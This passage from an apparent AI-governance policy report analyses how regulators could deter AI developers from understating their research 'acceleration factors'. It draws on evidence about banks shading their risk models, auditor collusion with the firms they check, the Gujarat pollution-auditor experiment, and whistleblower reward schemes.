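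Reverse causation would hide this pattern rather than produce it. A bank that reports lower risk raises its capital ratio, so banks that understate risk should look better capitalised than others. The bias was also smaller for companies with publicly traded shares, which outsiders know more about.

Plosser and Santos also find that the estimates of low-capital banks explain less of the interest rates on their loans. These banks evidently set prices using information they left out of their reports. A supervisor can see the capital ratio, so it could add back 0.07 points for each missing point of capital, but this wouldn't restore the missing information. The same difficulty arises in the model with unknown incentives, where the regulator can correct an average bias but not the noise around it.

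*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks gave substantially different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Much of the disagreement may therefore be ordinary modelling error rather than deliberate shading.

The German evidence is stronger, because the rules there changed at different times for different loans. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021 working paper; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) uses a sample of 1,603 German banks. Of these, 45 chose to set capital requirements with their own models after the 2007 reform, and they had 66,045 lending relationships in 2008. Supervisors had to approve the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules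 and others under the old ones. The bank estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for loans under the new rules affected its capital requirements.

The main test compares loans to the same company from two of these banks in the same year, when one loan was already under the new rules and the other wasn't. The reported default probability was 22% to 29% lower for the loan under the new rules, where it affected required capital. For a typical loan, that cut the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

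Behn and colleagues also compared the banks' reports with actual defaults. In every year from 2008 to 2012, more of the loans under the new rules defaulted than the banks had predicted. Using the actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks charged average interest of 8.8% on these loans, compared with 7.9% on loans still under the old rules, so it is hard to believe they thought the loans under the new rules were safer.

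Perhaps few bankers lied outright. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its reported default probability didn't change significantly. But loans granted in the year after the reform defaulted more often than predicted, and in 2009 this gap was about 0.8 percentage points wider than for loans granted in the year before it. Behn and colleagues describe banks using the discretion that the rules gave them, and don't allege fraud. The gap was wider under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. It was apparently narrower for the very few borrowers with an outside credit rating, which a supervisor could have compared with the bank's own estimate.

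Incentives explain most of these results well, but perhaps too easily, because a theory that fits either of two different patterns gets less support from each. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the default probability saves the most capital on safe loans. Behn and colleagues find that banks understated risk most on safe loans, and attribute this to the greater savings there. Plosser and Santos find that capital mattered more for the estimates on risky loans, and argue that this is because a bank needs a bigger cut there to achieve the same saving. Both findings can be right, because Behn and colleagues measure understatement in percentages, while Plosser and Santos measure it in percentage points.

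### Floors under self-reported risk

Supervisors responded by limiting how far a bank's own figures could reduce its required capital. The final Basel III reforms, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, contain an output floor. When a bank uses its own models, its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. The reforms also stopped banks from using the most flexible models for loans to large companies.

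Suppose a bank has €100 billion in loans that the standard formula counts in full, and must hold capital equal to 8% of risk-weighted assets. Under the standard formula, it needs €8 billion. If its own models count the loans as only €60 billion, it would need €4.8 billion without a floor. The floor raises the count to €72.5 billion, so the bank needs €5.8 billion. A model figure below €72.5 billion saves the bank nothing, so it has no reason to shade its figure below that level.

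The leverage ratio does not use the models. It requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, so this bank would need at least €3 billion however safe it claimed its loans were.

Floors also have a drawback. A bank whose loans really are as safe as it reports has to hold more capital than they warrant, and could switch to riskier loans without needing more capital. The first Basel rules put loans into broad categories with fixed capital charges, and critics soon complained that this encouraged banks to pick the riskiest loans in each category. Supervisors introduced models partly to solve that problem. A floor brings some of the problem back, but makes supervisors less dependent on the banks' own figures.

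An AI regulator could set a floor based on facts that other parties can confirm, such as a developer's computing power and spending. Every developer above a certain size would meet part of the obligation whatever it reported, and only the rest would depend on its acceleration factor. If φ is the share that everyone must meet, a fast developer gains only (1 − φ)D by lying, and with perfect audits the regulator has to audit a share

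p = (1 − φ)D / ((1 − φ)D + F)

of "low" reports. The table uses the standard example and adds a column for audits that catch only 15% of false reports.

| Share of the obligation that everyone meets | Audits needed if d = 1 | Audits needed if d = 0.15 | Average burden on slow developers, per filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | no rate is enough | nothing |
| 25% | 16% | no rate is enough | $70 million |
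| 50% | 11% | 74% | $140 million |
| 72.5% | 6% | 43% | $203 million |

Unlike a lighter obligation, a floor keeps the full $400 million of protection for fast developers, but slow developers pay for it. If audits work well, the regulator would be imposing $140 million in costs on slow developers to save less than $1 million in audit costs, which would make no sense. If audits catch only 15% of lies, deterrence is possible only with a floor of at least 30%. A floor does very little to make up for small fines, though. With a $1 million fine and a 72.5% floor, the regulator would still have to catch 99% of false reports.

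In the shading model, a floor that covers half the obligation cuts b from $100 million to $50 million. Developers then shade by 0.1 instead of 0.2, and each developer's waste falls from $10 million to $2.5 million.

### What carries over to acceleration factors

Banks and AI developers both design their own risk measures and understand them far better than the supervisor does. A large German bank may use over 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and a developer's estimate of its own acceleration can involve just as many judgements. Either can lower its reported figure without inventing a number, by choosing the more convenient of two defensible methods.

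The bank evidence also suggests when regulators should be more suspicious. Banks shaded their figures most when capital was scarce, which is when they gained most from a lower figure. A developer gains most from a low figure just before a major release, or when a rival is close behind. At those times, a correction that was right on average would be too small.

But the bank studies could measure shading only because the truth came out later or because someone else had estimated the same thing. Banks eventually learn whether a loan defaults, and they know their trading losses every evening. An acceleration factor can't be checked against an outcome in this way, because no developer can run its entire research programme a second time without the AI. A regulator could also compare rival developers' estimates only loosely, because each developer estimates a different acceleration factor, whereas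 two banks can estimate the same borrower's risk.

Detecting underreporting also takes a lot of data. Suppose 2.5% of a bank's loans default each year and the bank reports a default rate a quarter too low. A supervisor would have to follow about 4,000 independent loans for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. A developer that files quarterly provides only four acceleration factors a year.

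This affects both parts of the shading formula. Later defaults and trading losses make it costly for a bank to stray far from the truth, so they raise k. Only a developer's own documents and staff could expose its shading. If that reduces k from $500 million to $100 million, shading rises from 0.2 to 1.0, and a developer at 2.5 reports 1.5. The regulator could still correct for this if it knew b/k, but it has no record of past errors from which to estimate that ratio. It would be a mistake to apply the German figure and assume that developers understate their acceleration by a quarter.

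Regulators may be able to partly check firms' reports against their business decisions. The German banks charged more for loans that they reported as safe, which revealed that they thought those loans were riskier than reported. Similarly, how an AI developer divides computing power between human researchers and AI systems that do research on their own can show how useful it thinks those systems are. If a developer reports that AI barely speeds up its work but gives the AI systems half of its research computing, the regulator has good reason to ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the developer expecting next year's models to be more useful.

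## Auditors who depend on the firm they audit

The calculations so far treat the auditor as part of the regulator, so the regulator learns whatever an audit finds. But many auditors are separate businesses with their own income to protect, and a developer that stands to lose $2,000 million has a strong reason to offer its auditor money to withhold a damaging finding.

In 1986, Jean Tirole added a third player to the principal-agent model, a supervisor whom the principal hires to watch the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence of the agent's type and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide evidence but can't forge it. If the evidence would hurt the agent, the agent will pay the supervisor to hide it.

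### What it takes to outbid the firm

Let w be the reward that the regulator pays an auditor for showing that a "low" report is false. A developer loses D + F if the auditor reports the lie and nothing if the auditor buries it, so it would pay up to D + F for silence. The auditor will refuse every offer only if

w ≥ D + F.

In the standard example, the reward has to be at least $2,000 million, or 200 times the cost of the audit. The penalty wouldn't cover this, because the regulator collects only $1,600 million. The other $400 million is the cost of meeting the obligation, which nobody receives.

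If audits are perfect, however, the regulator never has to pay this reward, because developers that expect an honest audit will report truthfully and auditors will have no lies to find.

Imperfect audits make the reward expensive. If audits catch 78% of lies and wrongly condemn 5% of honest developers, the regulator would pay about $18 million per filing in rewards for false alarms. The reward would also encourage more false alarms. The supervisor in Tirole's model can't invent evidence, but an estimate of an acceleration factor depends on judgement. An auditor that earned $2 billion for each adverse finding could easily convince itself that one was justified, or charge honest developers for a clean report.

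Larger penalties increase the amount a developer would pay an auditor not to report a finding. With the $39.6 billion penalty that Becker's argument suggested, a developer would pay up to $40 billion. Under California's $1 million maximum, it would still pay up to $401 million, because the auditor's silence also saves it the $400 million cost of the obligation.

The regulator can offer a smaller reward if it audits more often. A developer caught lying would then buy the auditor's silence, but it would have to pay at least w, and that payment deters lying much as a fine does. Truth-telling is the developer's best choice if

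p·d·min(w, D + F) ≥ D.

With perfect audits, the regulator has to audit 40% of "low" reports if the reward is $1,000 million, and all of them if it is $400 million. If the auditor earns the same fee whatever it finds and has nothing else to lose, it may accept a very small bribe to stay silent, in which case no audit rate is high enough to deter false reports.

In 1993, Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied a different remedy, in which the principal can use a cheap auditor that might collude and an expensive one that won't, and can send the expensive one at random to check the cheap one. In the standard example, having the expensive auditor re-check one "low" report in five would deter lying even if the cheap auditor always kept quiet. The cheap auditor is therefore useful only when honest auditors are scarce.

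Suppose the honest auditors can re-check only 5% of "low" reports, while the cheap auditor examines all of them. A developer that lies expects to lose $100 million through re-checks, so buying the cheap auditor's silence would have to cost it another $300 million to deter the lie. Auditors can also be judgment-proof, so threatening to ruin a dishonest one achieves little. If the auditing firm is worth $20 million, a 5% chance of losing everything adds only $1 million to the price of its silence.

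A developer rarely needs to bribe an auditor with cash, because it can offer the next contract, consulting work or a job. These favours are harder to arrange than a bank transfer and have limits, since no developer could plausibly pay $2 billion for an audit. If the developer would spend $2 billion but only 5% of it reached the auditor in a useful form, a reward of $100 million would be enough to keep the auditor honest. Bans on side contracts and on staff moving straight from an auditor to its client help by reducing that percentage.

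### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who take readings three times a year and report to the state's pollution board. From the start, the board certified auditors and could decertify them for false reports, and no auditing firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

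Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half for the new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
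- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also re-checked plants that were still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of airborne particle readings were above the legal limit, but in the re-checks 59% were. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't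 come only from attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The worst polluters made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly.

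The board's enforcement practices probably explain why. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if its pollution was extreme.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received them all together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail alone. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked them. Re-checks would be less effective if plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient. Random assignment wouldn't produce proper readings if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking them.

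Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers didn't randomise its timing and something else may have changed at the start of the year.

The bonus was tiny compared with the theory's minimum. The gap between the best and worst pay was 17,500 rupees (about $350), and a plant at risk of closure would surely have paid more than that to hide a bad reading. The system worked anyway, perhaps because much of the false reporting came from auditors avoiding the work of measuring. The condition w ≥ D + F gives the reward needed when a bribe is as easy as a bank transfer, and a regulator may need to offer far less where bribes are harder to arrange. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and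 colleagues warn that the re-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

An AI regulator could copy the central pool more easily than the accuracy bonus, because a second auditor of an acceleration factor can only make another estimate, whereas a college can take a second reading from the same chimney. Suppose each auditor's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, and one auditor lowers its estimates by 0.5. The regulator would need about 16 re-checked audits to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. With seven developers each audited once a year, that would take more than two years, even if the same auditor did every audit.

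### Who chooses and pays the auditors of AI developers

Outside testing of AI models currently resembles Gujarat's old system, except that nobody has to take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes developers that volunteer for assessments, negotiate confidential contracts one at a time, and have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. Philanthropy and payments from developers fund the assessors. The assessors also need developers' goodwill to get access to future models, so they may feel pressure to soften their conclusions. In the model, w is negative because an auditor can lose by reporting a bad finding even if nobody offers it anything to keep quiet.

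Most assessors can only query a model as a customer would, and rarely for more than a few weeks. They can learn little about an acceleration factor this way. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan said at a September briefing that the tests developers publish may not represent how they use their models.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit:

| Level | Rough cost | Main limits and conditions |
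|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000–600,000 | Auditors take most company statements at face value |
| 2 | $1 million or more | Auditors rely mainly on direct evidence but assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Auditors can detect most concealment, and someone other than the company pays |
| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Auditors can detect even determined cheating |

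Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers now and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. The second level should expose a developer that is careless or picks its most flattering test results. But a regulator worried that a developer is deliberately distorting its reports needs the third, which is also the lowest level that bars the developer from paying the auditor.

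They don't yet recommend a particular way to fund audits, because there is little evidence on which works best. Their options include an industry levy, a pool run by the regulator, and payment by insurers. A levy looks affordable, since auditing seven developers at $5 million a year each would cost $35 million a year, less than a tenth of one developer's obligation in the standard example.

Insurers are a riskier choice to pay the auditor. An insurer wants to know the truth about the developer before it sells a policy. But if the policy covers the penalty for false reports, the insurer would lose $1,600 million when the regulator learned of a lie after the sale, so it would want the auditor to report only to the insurer. Requiring auditors to send their findings directly to the regulator would prevent this, and would help no matter who pays them.

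### Audits in laws and voluntary promises

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Gujarat's experience suggests that compulsory audits aren't enough, because plants there could still look for a lenient auditor. The Illinois audits also check compliance, so they would cover an acceleration factor only if the rules or the developer's own framework relied on one.

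California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a state register of AI auditors. A register helps a regulator identify auditors and exclude the worst ones, but Gujarat also had certified auditors. Registered auditors still have a reason to please their clients unless the state also changes who hires and pays them.

Another California bill, SB 813, would have gone further in its original 2025 form. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence would have encouraged developers to accept scrutiny, but, like any legal benefit of passing an audit, it would also have increased what they would pay to pass. If the state had approved several certifiers, developers could also have chosen the most lenient.

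The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions could end the arrangement without legal penalty, although it might suffer some embarrassment.

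In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could raise the detection rate considerably. An auditor that visits once a year sees the documents the developer has prepared. An embedded evaluator who attends planning meetings might hear an internal estimate that contradicts the filing, even if nobody wrote it down. But under a voluntary pledge, the developer can decide whom to admit, which meetings they attend and what they may publish. Evaluators who spend every day with the staff may also come to share the company's views.

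Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring embedded auditors or supervisors at some AI companies, and point to American nuclear and bank regulation as models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants. It collects fees from the industry, but operators can't choose their inspectors or withhold payment from a strict one.

Bank supervision shows that a firm's ability to choose its supervisor matters even when the supervisor is a public agency. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is also funded by fees from the banks it supervises. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, changed its bank's charter and so moved from the Comptroller to another federal agency, which many critics considered more lenient. A levy on AI developers would work better if they couldn't choose which body received it.

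### The shortage of people who can do the work

The strongest practical objection to strict independence is that few outsiders know enough to audit an AI research programme. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports, has roughly 21 to 50 staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. AI can't yet reliably make up for the shortage. Gioino reports that Chan called the AI tools used to review the agents' records after the Hugging Face incident "super, super unreliable".

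Auditors gain much of their skill by working in or with the developers, so some dependence is hard to avoid and may even be worth accepting. Suppose a fully independent auditor with little experience catches 15% of lies, while an experienced one that depends on the developer catches 78% but suppresses half of what it finds. The second auditor still exposes 39% of lies, so the regulator can deter lying by auditing about 51% of "low" reports. With the first auditor, even auditing every "low" report would not be enough. But the dependent auditor may expose a smaller share of the most important findings, because a developer will press hardest to suppress those that would harm it most.

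A legislature could reduce this dependence without losing the auditors' skill. It could give accredited auditors a legal right to see computing records and internal forecasts and to interview staff, so they wouldn't need the developer's goodwill. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor could assume the worst, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy.

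Randomly assigning auditors every year would be wasteful if they needed months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits, and the same reasoning applies to AI research. But an auditor's employees may be tempted to go easy on a developer they hope to work for later, particularly in such a small field. A long ban on such moves would weaken that temptation, but it would also discourage some of the few people qualified to do the audits.

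## Rewards for employees who report false figures

A developer's own researchers already know much of what an outside auditor would need months to learn. They see which experiments AI systems run alone, and some of them see the internal estimates that a false filing would contradict. If one of them gives the regulator proof that a filing is false, the developer pays the same D + F as if an auditor had discovered it.

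### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose n employees know that a filing is false, and each reports it with probability q, whatever the others do. They all stay silent with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the lie comes out with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With 50 informed employees and q = 1%, the chance that at least one of them reports a false figure is about 39%. The standard example needs only 20%, so the developer would report truthfully even if the regulator never audited anyone. Having 23 informed employees would be enough.

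Audits that catch only 15% of false reports can't deter lying by themselves, but they can when employees might also expose the lie. If the regulator audits every "low" report and seven employees know the truth, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the combined chance of exposure is 1 − 0.85 × 0.99⁷ ≈ 21%.

The formula assumes that employees decide independently, but colleagues rarely do. Suppose that in nine firms out of ten, the staff are too loyal or too frightened to report anything, while in the tenth, each employee reports with probability 10%. The average q is still 1%, but 50 informed employees now expose only about 10% of lies, and adding more employees can't raise that above 10%. Managers also tend to know which kind of firm they run, and those with silent staff will lie because no employee will report them.

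Employees may also wait for each other to report, a problem Andreas Diekmann described in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose everyone who knows about a lie wants it exposed, but anyone who reports it suffers a loss equal to 80% of their benefit from the exposure. If they all follow the same strategy, two informed employees expose the lie with probability 36%, but 50 do so with probability only 20%, because each relies on the other 49. A reward for the first person to report would give them a reason not to wait.

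Employees can also become more willing to speak out when their colleagues do. IFP notes that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop the tools to pace automated AI research. But signing a policy letter with many others is much safer than exposing one's employer.

A developer can also limit how many employees know that its figures are false. If each employee who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it (q = 1%), the developer could tell 22 employees and keep the chance of exposure just below 20%. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, argues that some reward schemes discourage employers from hiring people who might later report them. Automating research with AI could also reduce n, even if the developer isn't trying to avoid reports, because it would need fewer researchers. The developers that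 regulators most want to watch may therefore have the fewest employees who could report them.

### What American reward schemes achieved

The United States has paid informers since the Civil War, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army. Under the False Claims Act of 1863, a private person can sue a firm that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. The share is now 15% to 30%, and the firm can owe three times the damage. *Carrots and Sticks of Whistleblowing*, by Cowart, Schulzke and Jackson, reports that awards have averaged about 15% of recoveries. Under a scheme that Congress created in 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informers 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected, but only if the sanctions exceed $1 million.

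Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed each one. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare firms get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for other differences between industries. The gap is good evidence that money matters, but it doesn't measure q, because the study covers only frauds that became public and nobody knows how many healthcare employees kept quiet about the rest.

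Dyck and colleagues found that, of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Successful claimants under the False Claims Act collected an average of $46.7 million, but most employees in the study had no claim to a reward. The study also found no sign that the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. Its data end only two years after the law passed, so this is weak evidence that protection fails, but it does not support the idea that protection alone is enough.

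A larger study is more reassuring about what happens to whistleblowers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, examined more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act and traced up to 1,168 of the employees who brought them. These employees earned up to 8.6% less than similar colleagues, a difference of about $6,500 a year. They could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover that loss for more than 20 years. Retaliation was still common, and only 21% of cases involved none.

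Dey and colleagues also studied appeals court decisions that increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn, at different times in different parts of the country. The courts bound by those decisions then received 6.9% more lawsuits. Government investigations of these suits lasted 36.5% longer, and slightly more of them ended in a settlement. Both results suggest that the larger rewards did not mainly attract baseless claims. Employees also did not become less likely to raise the problem inside the firm first.

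If q rose by the same 6.9%, the chance of exposure with 50 informed employees would go from 39% to about 42%. That gain is small, but the courts were adding to a scheme that already paid well, and introducing a reward where none exists might do more. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes research by Lee that compares firms before and after such schemes applied to them. Becoming subject to a state false claims act reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and the SEC's scheme had a similar effect.

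### How large the reward should be

Let c be what an employee expects to lose by reporting a lie, s the probability that the report succeeds, and R the reward. An employee who cares only about money reports when

s·R ≥ c.

Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, finds that the reward should be larger when employees lose more by reporting (a higher c) and when true reports are more likely to fail. Young employees at a start-up, who have long careers to lose, should therefore be offered more than car workers about to retire. The reward should also rise with the ratio of the violator's gain to the sanction, because a sanction that is small relative to the gain deters only if exposure is very likely, which requires more employees to be willing to report.

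In the standard example, 50 informed employees deter lying if each has a 0.45% chance of reporting it. If the fine were California's maximum of $1 million, each would need an 11% chance of reporting. Persuading that many employees would take a much larger reward, but a reward set as a fixed share of the fine would be 1,600 times smaller than in the standard example.

To keep a false figure secret, the developer would have to match the regulator's reward for every person who has proof. If a single auditor has proof, the reward must be $400 million to make silence as expensive as the obligation, but $8 million is enough if 50 employees each have it. The regulator would pay only if somebody proved a lie, which would be rare if the reward worked.

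Large rewards may also attract false accusations. Suppose each of 50 employees at an honest developer has a 0.1% chance of making a false accusation that succeeds. The developer would then face a 4.9% chance of losing $2 billion, or an average loss of about $98 million per filing. In Givati's *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), the best reward doesn't consistently rise or fall as this risk grows. Paying whistleblowers is better than employing investigators when the risk of false reports is small. Above some level of risk, a reward presumably attracts so many false reports that employing investigators is better.

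In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino conclude that when retaliation is severe, rewards for whistleblowers and penalties for fraudulent reports should both be larger. Their remedy depends on courts that can tell a true report from a false one.

Even without rewards, protection can attract false reports. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment in which protection that was easy to get increased both true and false reports. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence.

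Many employees who report their employers don't do it for money. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) compares several psychological theories of why they do it, and finds that the best policy depends on which theory is right. In general, the best policy doesn't impose the largest possible penalties or investigate every complaint, even if investigations are free. For example, a researcher might expose a false filing if the firm would only be fined, but not if the penalty would bankrupt it and put her friends out of work.

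A penalty of $3,600 million would halve the chance of exposure needed to deter lying in the standard example, from 20% to 10%. With 50 informed employees, each one's chance of reporting, q, could then fall from 0.45% to 0.21%. If the larger penalty made employees so reluctant to report that q fell below 0.21%, the developer would start to lie.

### Hiding the source and pardoning the staff

A regulator that acts on every tip may soon stop receiving tips. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) models a wrongdoer who threatens to retaliate against a potential informer if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes only after a tip, the wrongdoer can infer from any intervention that the informer reported and retaliate only in those cases, so the informer stays silent.

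Suppose only one researcher could expose a developer's lie, and there is a 10% chance that she does. If the regulator audits only after tips, the developer can infer from an audit that she talked. If the regulator also audits a random one in five of the "low" reports that drew no tip, an audited developer that lied should put that chance at 36%. If it keeps the random audits but acts on only half of its tips, the chance falls to 22%. The regulator then leaves half of its tips unused, but may receive more of them. Even random audits that find nothing are useful, because they make it harder for the developer to tell which audits followed a tip.

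The employees with the best evidence may have helped to prepare the false figures. Angelucci and Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, study employees whose misconduct benefits them but harms their employer and everyone else, such as skipping safety rules. If such an employee confesses, the authority should reduce the firm's sanction somewhat to give the firm a reason to encourage confessions. A confessing employee who doesn't mind risk should escape punishment entirely. But if the employer reports the employee, the authority should punish him in full, although existing schemes often shield him.

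The discount for the firm works less well against false acceleration factors, because the firm itself gains from the lie. If the regulator relied on employees alone and halved the $1,600 million penalty whenever one of them exposed the lie, it would need a 33% chance of exposure instead of 20%. Pardoning the employee doesn't have this drawback. Dyck and colleagues found that avoiding legal liability mattered more than money to many employees. A law could therefore make staff personally liable for knowingly falsifying an indicator and pardon the first to confess. That incentive wouldn't depend on the size of the firm's fine.

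### Protection without payment

AI laws currently protect some employees who speak up, but don't pay them for it. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees or to silence them by contract. IFP thinks this protection could cover reports about automated research if the employee reasonably believes that the research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. But the act protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other researchers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected lawbreaking. No law yet requires developers to report an acceleration factor, so it may be hard to show that a misleading one is illegal.

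The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. Dey and colleagues point out that the directive doesn't require member states to offer rewards. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, find that American and European rules differ considerably on both rewards and protection. A European law may also do little to help a researcher fired in San Francisco.

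Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of the law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It would offer remedies for retaliation, such as reinstatement and back pay, but no reward for information. The bill had not become law by August 2026, when IFP recommended legislation of this kind. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

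The older reward schemes would rarely reward employees who report false risk figures. The False Claims Act concerns the government's money, so it would apply mainly if a developer used a false figure to win or keep a federal contract. The SEC could pay for a tip that a developer had misled its investors. But a developer has more reason to exaggerate its speed to investors than to hide it from them, so a falsely low figure in a safety filing could fall outside both schemes.

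AI researchers also have unusually large sums to lose. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. A contract generally can't stop an employee from reporting a crime to the government, but few employees would want to rely on that protection with most of their savings at stake.

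Ordinary equity also discourages employees from reporting, even if they haven't promised to stay silent. Suppose a researcher holds $5 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 50% chance she will lose them if she reports that a filing is false. Her expected loss from reporting is $2.5 million.

Her report might also fail. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier version of the 2021 study, found that only 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement. If her chance of success is also 30%, the reward has to be about $8.3 million.

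A 30% share of California's maximum fine would be $300,000, or $90,000 to the employee after allowing for the chance of failure. Even the entire fine would not come close to compensating her. A 30% share would be enough only if the fine were about $28 million. In the standard example, about half a percent of the penalty would be enough. A legislature that keeps fines small would therefore have to fund fixed rewards from another source, such as a levy on developers, to compensate employees.

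### What an employee can know

Employees, like auditors, can only estimate an acceleration factor, and colleagues may honestly disagree about it. Suppose a developer correctly reports a factor of 1.3. If its 50 researchers' estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.5, two or three of them will put the factor above 2.12, the threshold at which the auditor in the earlier example would call the report false. With a standard deviation of 1, about ten would. A large reward would give all of them a reason to make a sincere but mistaken accusation against an honest developer.

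As with an audit, the developer's internal estimate would be much better proof, but perhaps only five people have seen both the board's estimate and the filing. If each of them reports with probability q = 1%, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. To reach the 20% that the standard example needs, q would have to be 4.4%. These people are also likely to be senior and to hold a lot of equity.

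A reward for evidence of specific acts of falsification would bring in more potential witnesses and make it easier for courts to tell true reports from false ones. Such acts could include changing computing logs or telling employees to sign off experiments that AI systems had run alone.

Even then, the evidence may take time to collect. Iwasaki's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* notes that employees need stronger evidence to persuade a regulator than to persuade their own compliance department, and often can't get it until well after they notice a problem. Many therefore report internally first. In the False Claims Act lawsuits, the employees said that firms mostly ignored their complaints, tried to cover up the problem in 10% of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. An internal complaint about a false acceleration factor would also give the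 developer time to prepare a defence of its method.

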